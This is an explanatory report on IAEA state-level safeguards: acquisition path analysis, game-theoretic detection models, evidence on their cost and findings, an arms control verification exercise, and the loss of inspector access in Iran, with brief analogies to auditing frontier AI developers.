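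The group turns the approach into an annual implementation plan, a schedule of activities in the state and at the agency's headquarters in Vienna. It can revise the plan during the year if something unexpected turns up. Afterwards, it evaluates whether the planned activities suited the objectives, whether inspectors completed them all, and whether the work was good enough to reach the intended level. If the work fell short on an objective, the group can schedule more.

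For declared plants, the intended level can be a number, such as a 90% chance of detecting a loss within a month. Undeclared activities are much harder to treat this way. Arno (2022), in *Performance Targets for IAEA Detection of Undeclared Nuclear Activities*, infers from the IAEA's presentations that its targets for these activities would specify how often analysts at headquarters should carry out particular studies and, where possible, how often inspectors should visit under the additional protocol.

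A frequency is easy to schedule and audit, but it measures effort rather than the chance of detection. An analyst who reviews satellite images of a region four times a year might have a good or a poor chance of noticing a hidden plant. The new plans share this weakness with the old checklists, but they direct the effort towards steps that matter, so analysts are more likely to be looking for something the state could build.

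### One conclusion for the whole state

Every year, the group sets out its findings in a state evaluation report. Senior staff and a departmental committee review it, and the committee recommends a conclusion to the Director General, who presents the conclusions for all states to the board.

The most favourable conclusion the IAEA can draw about a state is the "broader conclusion" that all its nuclear material remained in peaceful activities. The IAEA can draw it only for a state that has both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an additional protocol. It must have found no sign that the state diverted declared material, and no sign of undeclared material or activities anywhere in the state. It must also have checked thoroughly enough that it would probably have found such signs, and have dealt with the questions that arose. The agency drew the first broader conclusion in 1999 and reconsiders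 each one every year. If it finds no diversion but has not finished evaluating possible undeclared activities, it concludes only that declared material remained in peaceful use.

According to Bytchkov and Cooley, 69 states had the broader conclusion at the end of 2019, and another 62 had both agreements but not the conclusion. Cooley and Moran attribute some of the missing conclusions to poor cooperation. A state's conduct does not affect the list of paths, but it does affect whether the state receives the conclusion, because an uncooperative state can leave questions open for years.

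The IAEA says that it offers credible assurance and that absolute assurance is impossible. Even so, a state for which it has drawn the broader conclusion can move to integrated safeguards, an optimized and often lighter set of checks. Cooley and Moran give the example of used fuel from power reactors, where the agency might then accept a lower chance of detecting a removal, or a longer delay before detecting it.

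The case for lighter checks on used fuel is that a bomb-maker can do little with it without a reprocessing plant, and the IAEA has already looked for a hidden plant and found no sign of one. The checks on the fuel therefore depend on how good that search was. If it missed a plant, lighter checks at the reactor would make it easier for the state to supply that plant with used fuel, as Lyman feared.

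### Agreements that cover only named items

Some states have not placed all their nuclear material under safeguards. India, Israel and Pakistan, which are outside the NPT, have agreements that cover specified plants, materials or equipment. The five nuclear-weapon states that the NPT recognizes have voluntary agreements under which the IAEA selects facilities from a list each state offers.

For these states, the agency uses diversion path analysis, in which its staff list the ways a state could remove safeguarded material from a plant or misuse a safeguarded item. At a research reactor, these include taking fresh fuel, fuel from the core or used fuel, and irradiating undeclared targets. At an enrichment plant, a state could take uranium from the feed, the enriched product, the leftover depleted uranium or the machinery.

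Analysts can do this as carefully as they would for any other state, but they are entitled to consider less. A diversion path analysis of a reactor can include the removal of used fuel, but the agreement does not require the agency to find out whether the state has a secret plant to process that fuel. An audit that covers only the models a company has named, however thorough, resembles diversion path analysis more than acquisition path analysis.

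### Why two groups could reach different plans

Acquisition path analysis leaves more for each evaluation group to decide than the uniform Safeguards Criteria did. Bytchkov and Cooley warn that the results depend on the group's judgement of what a state can do and how long it would need to acquire what it lacks.

Small differences in time estimates can matter a great deal because of the five-year limit. Suppose a second group studies the invented state and estimates that it would need one more year to build an enrichment plant. Path C would then take 5.5 years and drop off the list, leaving no path that involves enrichment. If the group instead estimates that the state would need one year less, C would take 3.5 years and D would take 5, so both would be on the list. Staff might schedule no work aimed specifically at hidden enrichment in the first case, while looking for it could be one of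 their main tasks in the second.

Outsiders would have trouble noticing such a difference because a state-level approach is an internal document. The agency discusses relevant parts of it with the state concerned but does not give even that state the document. Bytchkov and Cooley therefore wanted the IAEA itself to compare the approaches and check that their objectives and measures were consistent.

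The agency had already begun to standardize the work. *Enhancing Consistency In The Development Of State-level Safeguards Approaches*, by Renis and Aparo of the IAEA, described improvements to the agency's methods and internal standards. A larger effort, the State-Level Approach Improvement Project, followed. According to Arno, it aimed to give groups standard guidance for judging what a state is capable of, which steps deserve priority, and what work those priorities require. *Introducing a Digitized IAEA Acquisition Path Analyses* (Koudelka, Yang and colleagues, 2022) reports that the IAEA asked for reference materials to help groups judge whether a state was capable of completing a given step.

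Groups also needed a common way to decide how much checking was enough. *Performance Targets for Safeguards Effectiveness at the State Level* describes performance targets as essential to the state-level concept, because the agency needs them to set the frequency and intensity of its measures. If two groups agree that hidden reprocessing is a high priority but have no common target, one may plan two site visits a year while the other plans six.

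### Pathfinder

*PATHFINDER* (Vincze, Mesojedec and colleagues, 2026) describes software that the improvement project produced to reduce these inconsistencies. Three of its four authors work in the IAEA's safeguards department and one works at Los Alamos.

An evaluation group uses Pathfinder to carry out its acquisition path analysis in a standard way. The software then applies the IAEA's path coverage goals, which set how well the agency's checks should cover a path. It assigns performance targets to the technical objectives for individual steps to meet the goal for a path. It then uses those targets to work out the minimum frequency and intensity of the measures that the group needs to plan.

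In the invented state, path A has two steps. The group would enter its assessment of the path, and the coverage goal would apply to the path as a whole. Pathfinder would assign one target for detecting the removal of used fuel and another for detecting hidden reprocessing. The result might be a minimum number of inspections at the power reactor each year, and a minimum number of satellite-image reviews and visits to research institutes. The group could plan more than the minimum.

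This makes it easier to explain why two states receive different amounts of inspection. States with similar paths and capabilities should have similar minimum plans. If the plans differ, a reviewer can trace the difference to a particular estimate, such as the time needed to build an enrichment plant, and ask the group to justify it. With a purely written analysis, the reviewer would first have to work out how the group got from its estimates to its inspections.

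More consistent estimates can still be wrong. A state may have a skilled workforce or a secret supplier that no evaluation group knows about, and the software will then calculate a precise minimum from a wrong starting point. Common guidance also makes the groups more likely to make the same mistakes. When they work separately, one may overestimate the time needed to build a certain type of plant while another gets it right. If the shared reference material contains that overestimate, every group that relies on it will give too little attention to the same paths.

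## Mathematical models of paths and detection

Pathfinder takes an evaluation group's judgements and works out the minimum checks that follow from them. More than ten years earlier, researchers led from Forschungszentrum Jülich, a German research centre, had proposed a method that would do more of the analysis by calculation. They wanted the IAEA to treat states differently without discriminating against any of them. They argued that a calculation anyone could repeat would achieve this better than "reasoning-with-words".

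### From a network to a list of paths

The method has three stages, which Listner, Canty and colleagues, in *Quantifying Detection Probabilities for Proliferation Activities in Undeclared Facilities*, set out in full. Analysts first draw the state's options as a network like the one in Karen Miller's prototype, with forms of nuclear material as its nodes and processes as its edges. There are four kinds of edge:

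- diverting material from a declared facility;
- misusing a declared facility;
- processing material at a hidden facility;
- importing material in secret.

If a state has no enrichment plant, the analysts delete the edges for misusing one. They always keep the edges for hidden enrichment, because any state might build a plant in secret.

Experts then grade each edge for technical difficulty, time and cost, from 0 (very attractive to the state) to 3 (very unattractive). The edge's weight is the mean of the three grades, so a low weight means an attractive step. Because the grades are averaged, a step that is extremely difficult but quick and cheap (grades of 3, 0 and 0) has a weight of 1, the same as a step graded 1 on all three.

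In the second stage, software lists every path through the network that ends at weapons-usable material. It follows one path as far as it can, returns to the last junction and tries the next branch. A path's length is the sum of its edge weights. The software sorts the paths by length but keeps the long ones, because a state might prefer a difficult path that nobody is watching.

### The game between state and inspector

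The third stage is a two-player game. The state either complies or follows one of the paths, and the inspector chooses a combination of technical objectives. Each objective has a cost and gives some chance of detecting particular steps.

A state has to complete every step on a path, so each step gives the inspector another chance to notice. If the chances are independent, and p<sub>i</sub> is the chance of detecting step i, the chance of detecting the path somewhere along its n steps is

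P = 1 − (1 − p<sub>1</sub>)(1 − p<sub>2</sub>) … (1 − p<sub>n</sub>).

Suppose that an undetected violation is worth d to the state, detection costs it b, and compliance is worth 0. The state's expected result from following the path is (1 − P)d − Pb. Compliance is at least as good when this is zero or less, which means

P ≥ d ÷ (d + b).

False alarms raise the requirement slightly, because a state that may be wrongly accused gets less out of complying.

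This example uses invented values for the hypothetical state from the previous section. In path A, the state removes used fuel from its power reactor and extracts plutonium at a hidden plant. In path B, it irradiates secret targets in its research reactor and extracts the plutonium at a similar hidden plant. Success is worth 6 to the state on path A and 2 on path B, and detection on either path means a loss of 4. To deter the state, the inspector needs a detection probability of 6 ÷ (6 + 4), or 0.60, on path A and 2 ÷ (2 + 4), or 0.33, on path B.

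Path A has two steps. If the inspector is equally likely to detect each one, each step needs a detection probability of about 0.37 to give a 0.60 chance of detecting at least one (1 − 0.63² ≈ 0.60). Path B also ends at a hidden reprocessing plant, so a 0.37 chance of finding that plant is enough to deter B as well. The inspector does not need to check the conversion plant, the target workshop or the research reactor.

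Inspecting a shared step can cost more than inspecting each path separately. The inspector could ignore the hidden plant, raise the chance of detecting the removal of used fuel to 0.60, and have a 0.34 chance of detecting misuse of the research reactor. If cameras at two known reactors cost less than a search of the whole country, this is the better plan for these two paths.

Suppose the analysts have left out path C, in which the state takes uranium from the conversion plant and enriches it at a hidden plant. Neither plan includes a check on either step.

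| Path | Value if undetected | Detection chance needed | Chance under the shared-step plan | State's expected result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 0.60 | 0.60 | About 0 |
| B | 2 | 0.33 | 0.37 | −0.2 |
| C (not listed) | 1 | 0.20 | 0 | +1 |

Path C is the least valuable of the three, but the state still does better by following it than by complying. More inspection of paths A and B would not change that. Extra steps in a path help the inspector, but the state can choose the path with the poorest coverage, as in the weakest-part rule that Baker and colleagues applied to AI chips.

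Listner and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player can do better by changing only its own. Sometimes this requires the inspector to be unpredictable. For example, suppose a state has two unconnected paths, each worth 2 to it, and faces a penalty of 4 if caught. The inspector can watch only one path each year, with a 0.9 chance of detecting a violation on it. If the inspector always watches the first path, the state takes the second. If the inspector chooses by tossing a coin, the chance of detection on either path is 0.45, above the 0.33 needed for deterrence, and the state complies.

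The software repeats the calculation under different spending limits to find the cheapest combination of objectives that reaches a given effectiveness. Effectiveness is 100% plus the inspector's expected score at equilibrium, where an undetected violation scores −1 (−100%) and compliance without an alarm scores 0. It is not the probability of detection, and it also depends on the scores for false alarms and detected violations, for which analysts may choose any values that preserve the order of preference.

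### A state with 2,060 paths

*Acquisition Path Analysis Quantified* (Listner, Niemeyer and colleagues, 2015) tests the method on a hypothetical state with a complex civilian nuclear industry. The software found 2,060 plausible paths, and the researchers selected 21 for the game. They gave the shortest path a value of 1 and the others values inversely proportional to their length, so a path twice as long is worth half as much.

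They also needed a figure for the cost of being caught. The IAEA had in the past treated a 90% chance of detection as sufficient at sensitive plants, so they applied that standard to the shortest path and worked backwards:

1 ÷ (1 + b) = 0.90, so b = 1/9.

With this figure, every path has its own target. Five of the 21 show the range.

| Rank among the 2,060 | What the state does | Length | Value | Detection target |
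|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Imports highly enriched uranium in secret | 2.33 | 1.00 | 90% |
| 5 | Diverts low-enriched uranium and enriches it further at a declared plant | 3.00 | 0.78 | 88% |
| 8 | Diverts used fuel and extracts plutonium at a declared plant | 3.67 | 0.64 | 85% |
| 125 | Diverts uranium ore, then concentrates, converts and enriches it at hidden plants | 6.00 | 0.39 | 78% |
| 1,509 | Follows an eight-step route from uranium ore to plutonium | 12.00 | 0.19 | 64% |

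The last path is five times as long as the first, but its target is only 26 percentage points lower because the penalty of 1/9 is small compared with the value of every path in the table. The value of success is nine times the penalty for detection on the first path and about 1.7 times on the last, so even a poor path is tempting unless the inspector is likely to detect it. The penalty was chosen to reproduce an existing standard and is not evidence of how any government weighs these outcomes.

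The highest target applies to a secret import. Because this is a single step, the inspector must reach a 90% chance of detection on that step rather than build it up over several. Listner and colleagues acknowledge that no model exists for estimating the chance of detecting secret imports or hidden plants. Their earlier studies showed that the results depend heavily on the value assumed for hidden activity, so they ran the game with several values.

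Stein, Rezniczek and colleagues later applied the same model to the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran in *Acquisition Path Analysis Modeling Using the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (2016). Earlier papers had applied it to two hypothetical states. They judged the model useful and suggested improvements. In *Developing a Tool for Acquisition Path Analysis and Strategy (TAPAS)* (2018), the model's developers presented a draft of a new version that would let several analysts work on the same data. These projects show that analysts can apply the method to a real country, but not that its probabilities are correct.

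### How far the assumptions hold

Multiplying the chances of missing each step is correct only if the detections are independent. In the example, path A had a 0.60 probability of detection because the inspector had two separate 0.37 chances to detect it. If both chances depended on the same source, such as one informant, the inspector would either detect both steps or miss both, and the probability of detection would be 0.37. The state's expected result from path A would then rise from about zero to 2.3.

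States can create this kind of dependence. *The potential of open source information in supporting Acquisition Pathway Analysis* (Renda, Kim and colleagues) lists ways a government might mislead outsiders, including controlling what its scientists publish, spreading purchases over many suppliers and claiming legitimate uses for equipment. A ban on publication could hide signs of both target-making and reprocessing. Checks that use different kinds of evidence, such as a camera and a soil sample, are less likely to fail together.

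The payoffs are also uncertain. If the state values path A at 12 instead of 6, the inspector needs a detection chance of 0.75 to deter it, and the plan that reached 0.60 is no longer enough. If the penalty falls from 4 to 1 and the value stays at 6, the inspector needs 0.86. The IAEA has little control over the penalty, because other governments decide how to respond to a violation. Inspections of the same quality could therefore deter a state in one year but not in another.

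The chance of detecting hidden activity is the weakest of the inputs. Listner and colleagues consider four ways to estimate it.

The simplest way to estimate the detection rate outside declared plants is to reuse the figure for declared plants. If the full set of inspections detects 90% of violations at declared plants, the analyst assumes that the full set of searches detects 90% elsewhere and that half the searches would detect 45%, although nobody can check whether this is true.

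Another way is to use Bayes' theorem, a rule for revising a probability given new evidence. The IAEA's physical model already lists signs of each activity. Suppose a sign appears in 80% of states with a hidden plant and 5% of states without one. If 1% of states have such a plant, a state that shows the sign has a 14% chance of having one. If 10% do, the chance is 64%. The result depends heavily on the starting probability, which nobody knows. To treat states alike, the IAEA would have to use the same starting probability for all of them, and Listner and colleagues concede that this hardly reflects reality.

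The analyst could instead divide the number of past violations that inspectors missed by the total number of past violations. There have been few cases to count. The count also leaves out violations that nobody ever discovered, so it will tend to overstate how often inspectors detect violations.

The last option is to split the inspector's analysis of information into five tasks (planning, collecting, processing, analysing and reporting) and estimate the chance of an error in each. If each task has an independent 10% chance of losing the vital clue, the overall chance of losing it is 41%. This could show which task to improve, but someone still has to estimate the five probabilities.

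Listner and colleagues present these options as a starting point for research. The IAEA can calculate its chance of detecting violations at declared plants, but not its chance of finding hidden ones. They want an estimate for hidden plants because the agency has to divide its budget between the two tasks. Ward and Schneider (2016), in *A Game Theoretic Approach to Nuclear Safeguards Selection and Optimization*, studied the easier problem of declared plants. They combined a game-theoretic model with simulated violations at a centrifuge enrichment plant to find how an inspectorate with a limited budget should spread its effort within and between facilities.

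### How long a path takes

Time is one of the three grades in the Jülich method, and it also determines which paths pass the IAEA's five-year test. Renda, Kim and colleagues call estimating completion time the most challenging part of path analysis, because analysts have to compare the difficulty of each step with a particular state's ability to carry it out.

Kim, Renda and Cojazzi (2016), of the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, reviewed the proposed methods and the historical evidence. They found that these estimates can be very uncertain and open to bias, which could make safeguards less effective and efficient. They also describe replacing human judgement with algorithms as contentious, and want evidence to settle the matter.

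An error in a grade has little effect in the hypothetical state. If an expert rates the time for one step of the fifth-ranked path one grade too high, the path's detection target falls from 88% to 86%. But at the five-year limit, the same kind of error can remove a path altogether, as one extra year did with path C in the invented state.

In an earlier report, Renda, Kim and Cojazzi (2015) proposed changes to the process:

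- a sounder basis for deciding which paths are plausible;
- a formal treatment of how difficult each step is in itself;
- an assessment of the uncertainty in the information that analysts collect;
- guidance on factors that the IAEA's list omits but that could change completion times.

To allow for the uncertainty, an analyst might record path C as taking 3.5 to 5.5 years and keep it on the list because the lower figure is within the limit. This would protect against a wrong estimate but give the inspector more paths to cover.

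### The routes that states chose

Past weapons programs are a partial test of whether technical grades predict what states do. In *Development of uranium and plutonium based nuclear weapons*, Grape, Branger and colleagues (2025) examined why each of ten states that they judge to have pursued nuclear weapons first chose uranium, plutonium or both.

Some countries' choices fit a ranking by difficulty and cost. Sweden never seriously considered enrichment because it thought the process too demanding and expensive, and it already had uranium and experience with reactors. South Africa's choice is harder to explain this way. It first hoped to sell enriched uranium, so it developed its own enrichment process, which was inefficient and needed enormous investment. The United States and the Soviet Union pursued both routes.

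Relations with other countries had more influence than most technical factors. France supplied Israel with a reactor and a reprocessing plant, and Canada supplied India with a reactor. Pakistan, North Korea and Iran shifted towards uranium after obtaining centrifuge technology through A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who had stolen designs from the Netherlands in the 1970s. Iraq changed course after Israel bombed its reactor in 1981. When enrichment went slowly, Iraq's leaders ordered the diversion of safeguarded reactor fuel in 1990.

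In the Jülich network, Khan's designs would have made hidden enrichment easier, quicker and cheaper, but they would not have added a new path, because hidden enrichment is already on every state's list. A list of paths can therefore be complete while its ranking is badly out of date, which is a good reason to keep low-ranked paths and review them when a state finds a new supplier.

The history also gives some reason to doubt the game, which assumes that the chance of detection influences the state's choice. Grape and colleagues found little sign that the need for secrecy determined whether states chose uranium or plutonium. The effect of safeguards and export controls varied, and in Pakistan's case the restrictions made smuggling networks more attractive. This evidence against the game is weak, because at least half of the ten states developed their weapons outside comprehensive safeguards.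 The study also compares two broad routes rather than the individual steps that inspectors watch, and it leaves out states that never started a programme because they expected to be caught.

### The 2014 arms control exercise

The nodes can represent things other than forms of nuclear material. Listner, Niemeyer and colleagues (2016), in *A strategic model for state compliance verification*, extended the mathematics to arms control and disarmament treaties, with paths that could end in hidden weapons or some other military capability. At a workshop in Ispra, Italy, in November 2014, specialists had discussed how the approach might work for such treaties.

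*Systems Approach to Arms Control Verification* (Allen, Dreicer and colleagues, 2015) describes an exercise in which two imaginary nuclear-armed states had agreed to cap their arsenals and deploy no more than 500 warheads each. Both could still make nuclear material, build warheads and load them onto several kinds of missile or aircraft. The participants, members of a European working group on verification, had to think of ways one state could cheat and decide what inspectors would need to detect. In this version of path analysis, the nodes were the forms and status of a weapon, such as "in reserve" or "deployed", and the edges were the steps between them.

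In one path, the state raised its deployed total from 500 to 660 by loading declared reserve warheads onto declared reserve aircraft, without a secret factory or any undeclared warheads. The warheads and aircraft were legal as long as they stayed in reserve, so an inspector who confirmed that each declaration was correct could still miss the violation.

The participants struggled to decide how much cheating to look for. The IAEA can organize its work around 8 kg of plutonium, but a warhead treaty has no agreed equivalent. One warhead above a limit of 500 might not threaten anyone, yet finding it could be a sign of more cheating. Allen and colleagues suggest that negotiators may need two figures, one for what inspectors should be able to detect and another for what would endanger the other side. Both might have to change if arsenals became much smaller.

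The grades for attractiveness also worked less well. A nuclear-armed state already knows how to do everything on the list, so technical difficulty does not distinguish the paths as clearly, and its military budget may already cover much of the cost. A state might want to deploy many warheads within days, or it might want to build a secret stockpile over many years because slow work is easier to hide. A scale that always treats faster paths as more attractive would rank the secret stockpile too low.

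Work on warhead parts is a strong warning sign in a state without nuclear weapons, but in these two states it was permitted and routine. Inspectors would need to know how much of it to expect before they could recognize an excess, and Allen and colleagues think this could require much more intrusive monitoring than past treaties did. A frontier AI developer resembles the nuclear-armed states in this respect, because large training runs and internal use of powerful models are its normal business.

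The participants could not calculate detection probabilities because the imaginary treaty had no agreed inspection methods. Instead, they used the paths to work out where inspection would be most useful. They found through discussion, without solving a game, that however a state obtained extra warheads, it had to put them on a missile or aircraft to deploy them. Allen and colleagues therefore suggest, as an early priority, making sure that undeclared warheads cannot be joined to delivery systems. They note that inspectors under New START, a treaty between the United States and Russia, already checked for the absence of warheads on such systems.

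## What the move to state-level evaluation cost and achieved

The IAEA has evaluated states as a whole for about thirty years, but the evidence on what the practice has cost and found is uneven. The agency publishes yearly totals for inspections and conclusions but keeps most of its evaluations of individual states confidential, so outsiders often have to rely on its own account of how well the method works. Iran is the main exception, because the agency's reports on Iran usually become public.

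### From one plan to 130

| Date | Milestone |
|---|---|
| 1995 | First state evaluation report |
| 1999 | First broader conclusion |
| 2001 | First state-level approach, for Australia |
| August 2014 | Approaches in use for 53 states |
| End of 2018 | Approaches for 130 states |
| June 2025 | Approaches for 45 states written or updated with a more standardized method |

All 53 state-level approaches in use in 2014 were for states under integrated safeguards, the often lighter checks that can follow the broader conclusion. These states included Japan, Germany and Canada, which have large nuclear industries, and the Holy See, Monaco and Palau, which have almost nothing to inspect. So for thirteen years the agency wrote individual approaches only for states about which it had already drawn that conclusion. The number of approaches more than doubled over the next four and a half years.

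The broader conclusion has spread more slowly. The European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)*, delivered to the IAEA's board in June 2026, gives the figures for 2025. The agency had drawn the conclusion for 75 states and was still evaluating 63 others with both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an additional protocol. At the end of 2019, the numbers were 69 and 62.

Reaching the broader conclusion can take several years of heavier inspection, and a state can lose it afterwards. Ukraine was under integrated safeguards in 2014. For 2025, the agency again could not draw the broader conclusion for Ukraine, because conditions outside the country's control prevented inspectors from verifying some declared material, although the agency found no sign of a proliferation concern.

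The agency has also stopped drawing some conclusions that it had drawn for years. Many states with little or no nuclear material have a small quantities protocol, which suspends most of the usual checks. The original version did not require a state to send an initial report on its nuclear material, and it suspended the IAEA's right to verify it. The board replaced that version in 2005, but some states kept it and still received a favourable conclusion each year.

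For 2024, the IAEA drew conclusions for only 175 of the 190 states where it applied safeguards. The other 15 all had the original protocol, according to JAEA, Japan's atomic energy agency. The IAEA should have stopped drawing conclusions for such states sooner, because a finding that declared material remained in peaceful use means little if the state never had to declare any.

### Inspection days and money

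In 2014, the IAEA gave its members a comparison of spending as evidence that state-level approaches had made safeguards more efficient.

| Group of states in 2014 | Number of states | Share of safeguarded material | Share of safeguards budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under integrated safeguards | 53 | 75% | About 50% |
| Both agreements, but no broader conclusion | 54 | About 2% | About 8% |
| Comprehensive agreement only | 55 | 2% | More than 20% |

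For each percentage point of the world's safeguarded material, the agency spent about 0.7% of its budget in the first group, 4% in the second and more than 10% in the third.

These figures fit the claim but are weak evidence for it, because they compare different states at one moment rather than the same states before and after the change. Much of the material in the first group was probably in used fuel from power reactors, which inspectors can check fairly cheaply. A state with a tiny stock of uranium still needs a country officer, a yearly evaluation and perhaps a visit. The third group also included Iran, whose disputed programme required far more inspection than its stock of material alone would suggest.

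Inspection time is a more direct measure. The IAEA counts it in person-days. A person-day is one inspector with access to a facility for up to eight hours on one day. A 2004 estimate put the saving from integrated safeguards at about 5% of all person-days, and about 20% at reactors and at plants that make low-enriched fuel. At power reactors in these states, the agency could aim to detect a removal of used fuel within a year instead of three months, and drop the quarterly visits. By a later estimate, this saved several hundred days of inspection.

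A statistical regression from 2024 points to a far larger saving. It used data from 1980 to 2022 to estimate how yearly person-days changed with several factors at once: the number of states under integrated safeguards, the number with additional protocols, the amount of material, the number and type of plants, remote monitoring, voluntary contributions and the passage of time. In the full model, each additional state under integrated safeguards was associated with about 176 fewer person-days a year.

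A simple test is to multiply that figure by the number of states. JAEA lists 70 states under integrated safeguards for 2023, so the total saving would be

70 × 176 = 12,320 person-days a year.

The trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International reported that inspectors spent more than 14,000 calendar days in the field in 2023. Without integrated safeguards, they would have needed more than 26,000, so these lighter checks would have cut their time in the field almost in half. A 5% saving would be about 700 days.

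Calendar days in the field, unlike person-days, can include days when an inspector is not inside a plant. In 2021, inspectors spent 2,136 extra days in the field because of quarantine. The number of person-days was therefore probably below 14,000, which would make the implied saving even larger in proportion and the result harder to believe.

The agency also cannot have saved the average of 176 days a year in states with almost nothing to inspect, such as the Holy See or Monaco. If half of the 70 states were like this, the agency would have had to save an average of about 350 days a year in each of the others.

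The regression's other estimates suggest why the figure is inflated. Each additional protocol was associated with an increase in person-days about as large as the saving. With about 140 protocols in force, that would add nearly 25,000 person-days, well above the total that inspectors spent in the field. Each extra stream of data from remote equipment was associated with about 2.5 more person-days, although the IAEA had credited remote monitoring with saving about 277 in 2010.

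Many of these quantities grew over the same years, and a state needs a protocol before it can come under integrated safeguards, so it is hard to separate their effects with this method. The two large figures make more sense together, because a state that adopts a protocol needs more inspection at first and less later, and may end up near its original level.

Counting inspections instead of person-days did not confirm the saving. In the full model, integrated safeguards had no statistically significant effect on the number of inspections, and additional protocols were associated with fewer inspections rather than more. A saving of about ten inspections per state appeared only in a version that left out the variables for material, plants and protocols, and that version explained little of the variation between years. The evidence as a whole supports a real saving at reactors, probably much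 closer to the 2004 estimate than to 12,000 days.

Person-days also omit the work of analysts in Vienna, so moving a task from an inspector to an analyst looks like a reduction in work. A single difficult state can occupy a large part of the safeguards department. The IAEA set up an office of more than 250 people to monitor the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. Most of them came from other parts of the department, which did not permanently replace them.

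The latest plans have changed the amount of fieldwork very little. According to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025), the more standardized method shifted the focus of inspections within states, but the expected number of yearly field activities stayed the same or fell in almost every state and rose slightly in a few.

The agency noted that this was consistent with the need to stay within its existing resources. Its earlier plans may already have been about the right size, or it may have set its new targets with the budget in mind. Outsiders cannot tell which without seeing the targets. Either way, the IAEA's *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* leaves little room for extra inspection, because it does not increase the budget, even for inflation, despite rising demand.

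### What the evaluations found

State-level evaluation was meant mainly to find what states had not declared, and secondarily to save money. In 2014 the IAEA told its members that evaluating all the information about a state had led to such findings "in a number of cases". The evaluations had found both nuclear material and activities that states should have placed under safeguards.

A case like this can begin when an environmental sample does not match a state's declaration about a site, or when inspectors on a short-notice visit under an additional protocol find fuel-cycle research that the state did not declare. A material balance at a declared plant would be unlikely to reveal either.

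The agency did not name the states or say how many cases there were or how serious they were. Undeclared material need not be part of a weapons programme, since a laboratory may have forgotten some old uranium in a storeroom. The statement is therefore good evidence that the method can find omissions, but it gives little idea of how well it would find a programme that a government was working hard to hide.

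The agency also reported better checks at declared plants that handle powders, liquids and gases, where it had used more randomly timed inspections. An operator who knows the date of the next visit can return missing material before inspectors arrive, but random visits make this much riskier. By 2014, inspectors could arrive at short notice at 46 facilities and had workable arrangements for unannounced inspections at 50. These visits help at plants the agency already knows about, so they strengthen the older facility checks as much as the evaluation of the whole state.

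### Iran

Iran has had a comprehensive safeguards agreement since 1974. It signed an additional protocol in 2003 but never brought it into force. It applied the protocol provisionally for some periods, the last ending in February 2021. Since then, the agency has not been able to make the protocol's short-notice visits anywhere in the country.

Whole-state evaluation found undeclared activity. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), which its board had requested, examined Lavisan-Shian, Varamin and Turquzabad, three undeclared locations. The agency judged that they had been part of an organized, undeclared nuclear programme that lasted until the early 2000s. Iran had not given a technically credible explanation for the nuclear material and activities there.

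Counting material at Iran's declared plants could not have shown what happened at these three places. But the agency's assessment reconstructed the programme about two decades after it had ended, too late to interrupt it. The board said Iran had failed to cooperate fully over undeclared locations since 2019.

On 12 June 2025, the IAEA's board found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement and found that the agency could not verify that Iran had diverted no nuclear material. Iran declared a new uranium enrichment plant at Isfahan the same day, and the agency planned to inspect it the next day. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites on the morning of 13 June, and the United States attacked three of them on 22 June. By the end of the month, the IAEA had decided to withdraw all its inspectors.

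The attacks left a large stock of enriched uranium unchecked. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026) estimates that on 13 June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60%. Inspectors had verified all but 8 kg of it. If all of it was at 60%, it contained

440.9 kg × 0.60 ≈ 265 kg of uranium-235,

or more than ten significant quantities. The agency's goal for such material is to detect a sudden loss within a month, but by November 2026 inspectors had been unable to check it for 17 months. Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, reported that Iran had still not told the agency what had happened to the stock.

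In September 2025, Iran and the agency agreed in Cairo on procedures for restarting inspections, and by November, according to the IAEA (2025), inspectors had visited many of the undamaged facilities. Iran ended the Cairo agreement on 20 November, the day the board passed another resolution on Iran. Further American and Israeli attacks on 28 February 2026 stopped inspections again. Thirteen of Iran's 22 declared facilities had escaped damage in June 2025, but a year later inspectors had regained access only to those at the Bushehr nuclear power plant. Murphy reported that Bushehr was still the only site they had inspected in the quarter before the November 2026 board meeting.

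Without access, the evaluation group could still use other sources, such as commercial satellite images. In early 2026, these showed regular vehicle traffic around the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan where Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20% and 60%. When the agency asked to inspect the tunnels, Iran replied that they had come under illegal attack. The images could show that someone was using the entrance, but not whether the uranium had been moved.

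Iran has declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, but inspectors find it almost as hard to check as an undeclared one. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) describes a confidential report in which the agency admitted that it did not know the plant's exact location, its status or whether it held nuclear material. Diplomats believed that the plant was inside the tunnel complex.

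Some of the gaps are older than the bombing. The agency lost access to Iran's centrifuge workshops in February 2021, so it cannot say how many centrifuges Iran has. Iran's shortest acquisition path would probably start with the uranium it had already enriched to 60% and end at a hidden enrichment plant. Analysts can easily identify that path, but they do not know where the uranium is and can only guess how quickly Iran could equip the plant.

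Iran blames the attacks for the loss of inspections. In February 2026, it told the agency that military aggression and continuing threats had made normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable". In November, Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026) reported the view of Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, that holding Iran responsible would reverse cause and effect. The agency accepts that the attacks created an unprecedented situation, and its Director General has repeatedly said that nobody should attack nuclear facilities. But the agency maintains that Iran cannot suspend the safeguards agreement under any circumstances.

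Iran's argument has some force for the damaged plants, since inspectors did leave because of the bombing. It does not apply to the three older sites, where questions had been open for years before the attacks. The agency detected a problem at those sites, investigated it and reported it, and the board formally found Iran in non-compliance. Iran still gave no credible explanation. Better analysis by the agency would not have produced one, because only Iran could answer the questions and give inspectors access, and only other governments could put serious pressure on it to do so.

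The European Union noted that, for 2025, the agency could draw no conclusion about material that Iran had previously declared at several facilities. War also kept inspectors away from declared material in Ukraine, but the agency reported no proliferation concern there. The missing measurements leave a similar gap in the accounting for both countries. Evaluating each state as a whole gives the agency a reason to treat them differently, although it cannot fill either gap.

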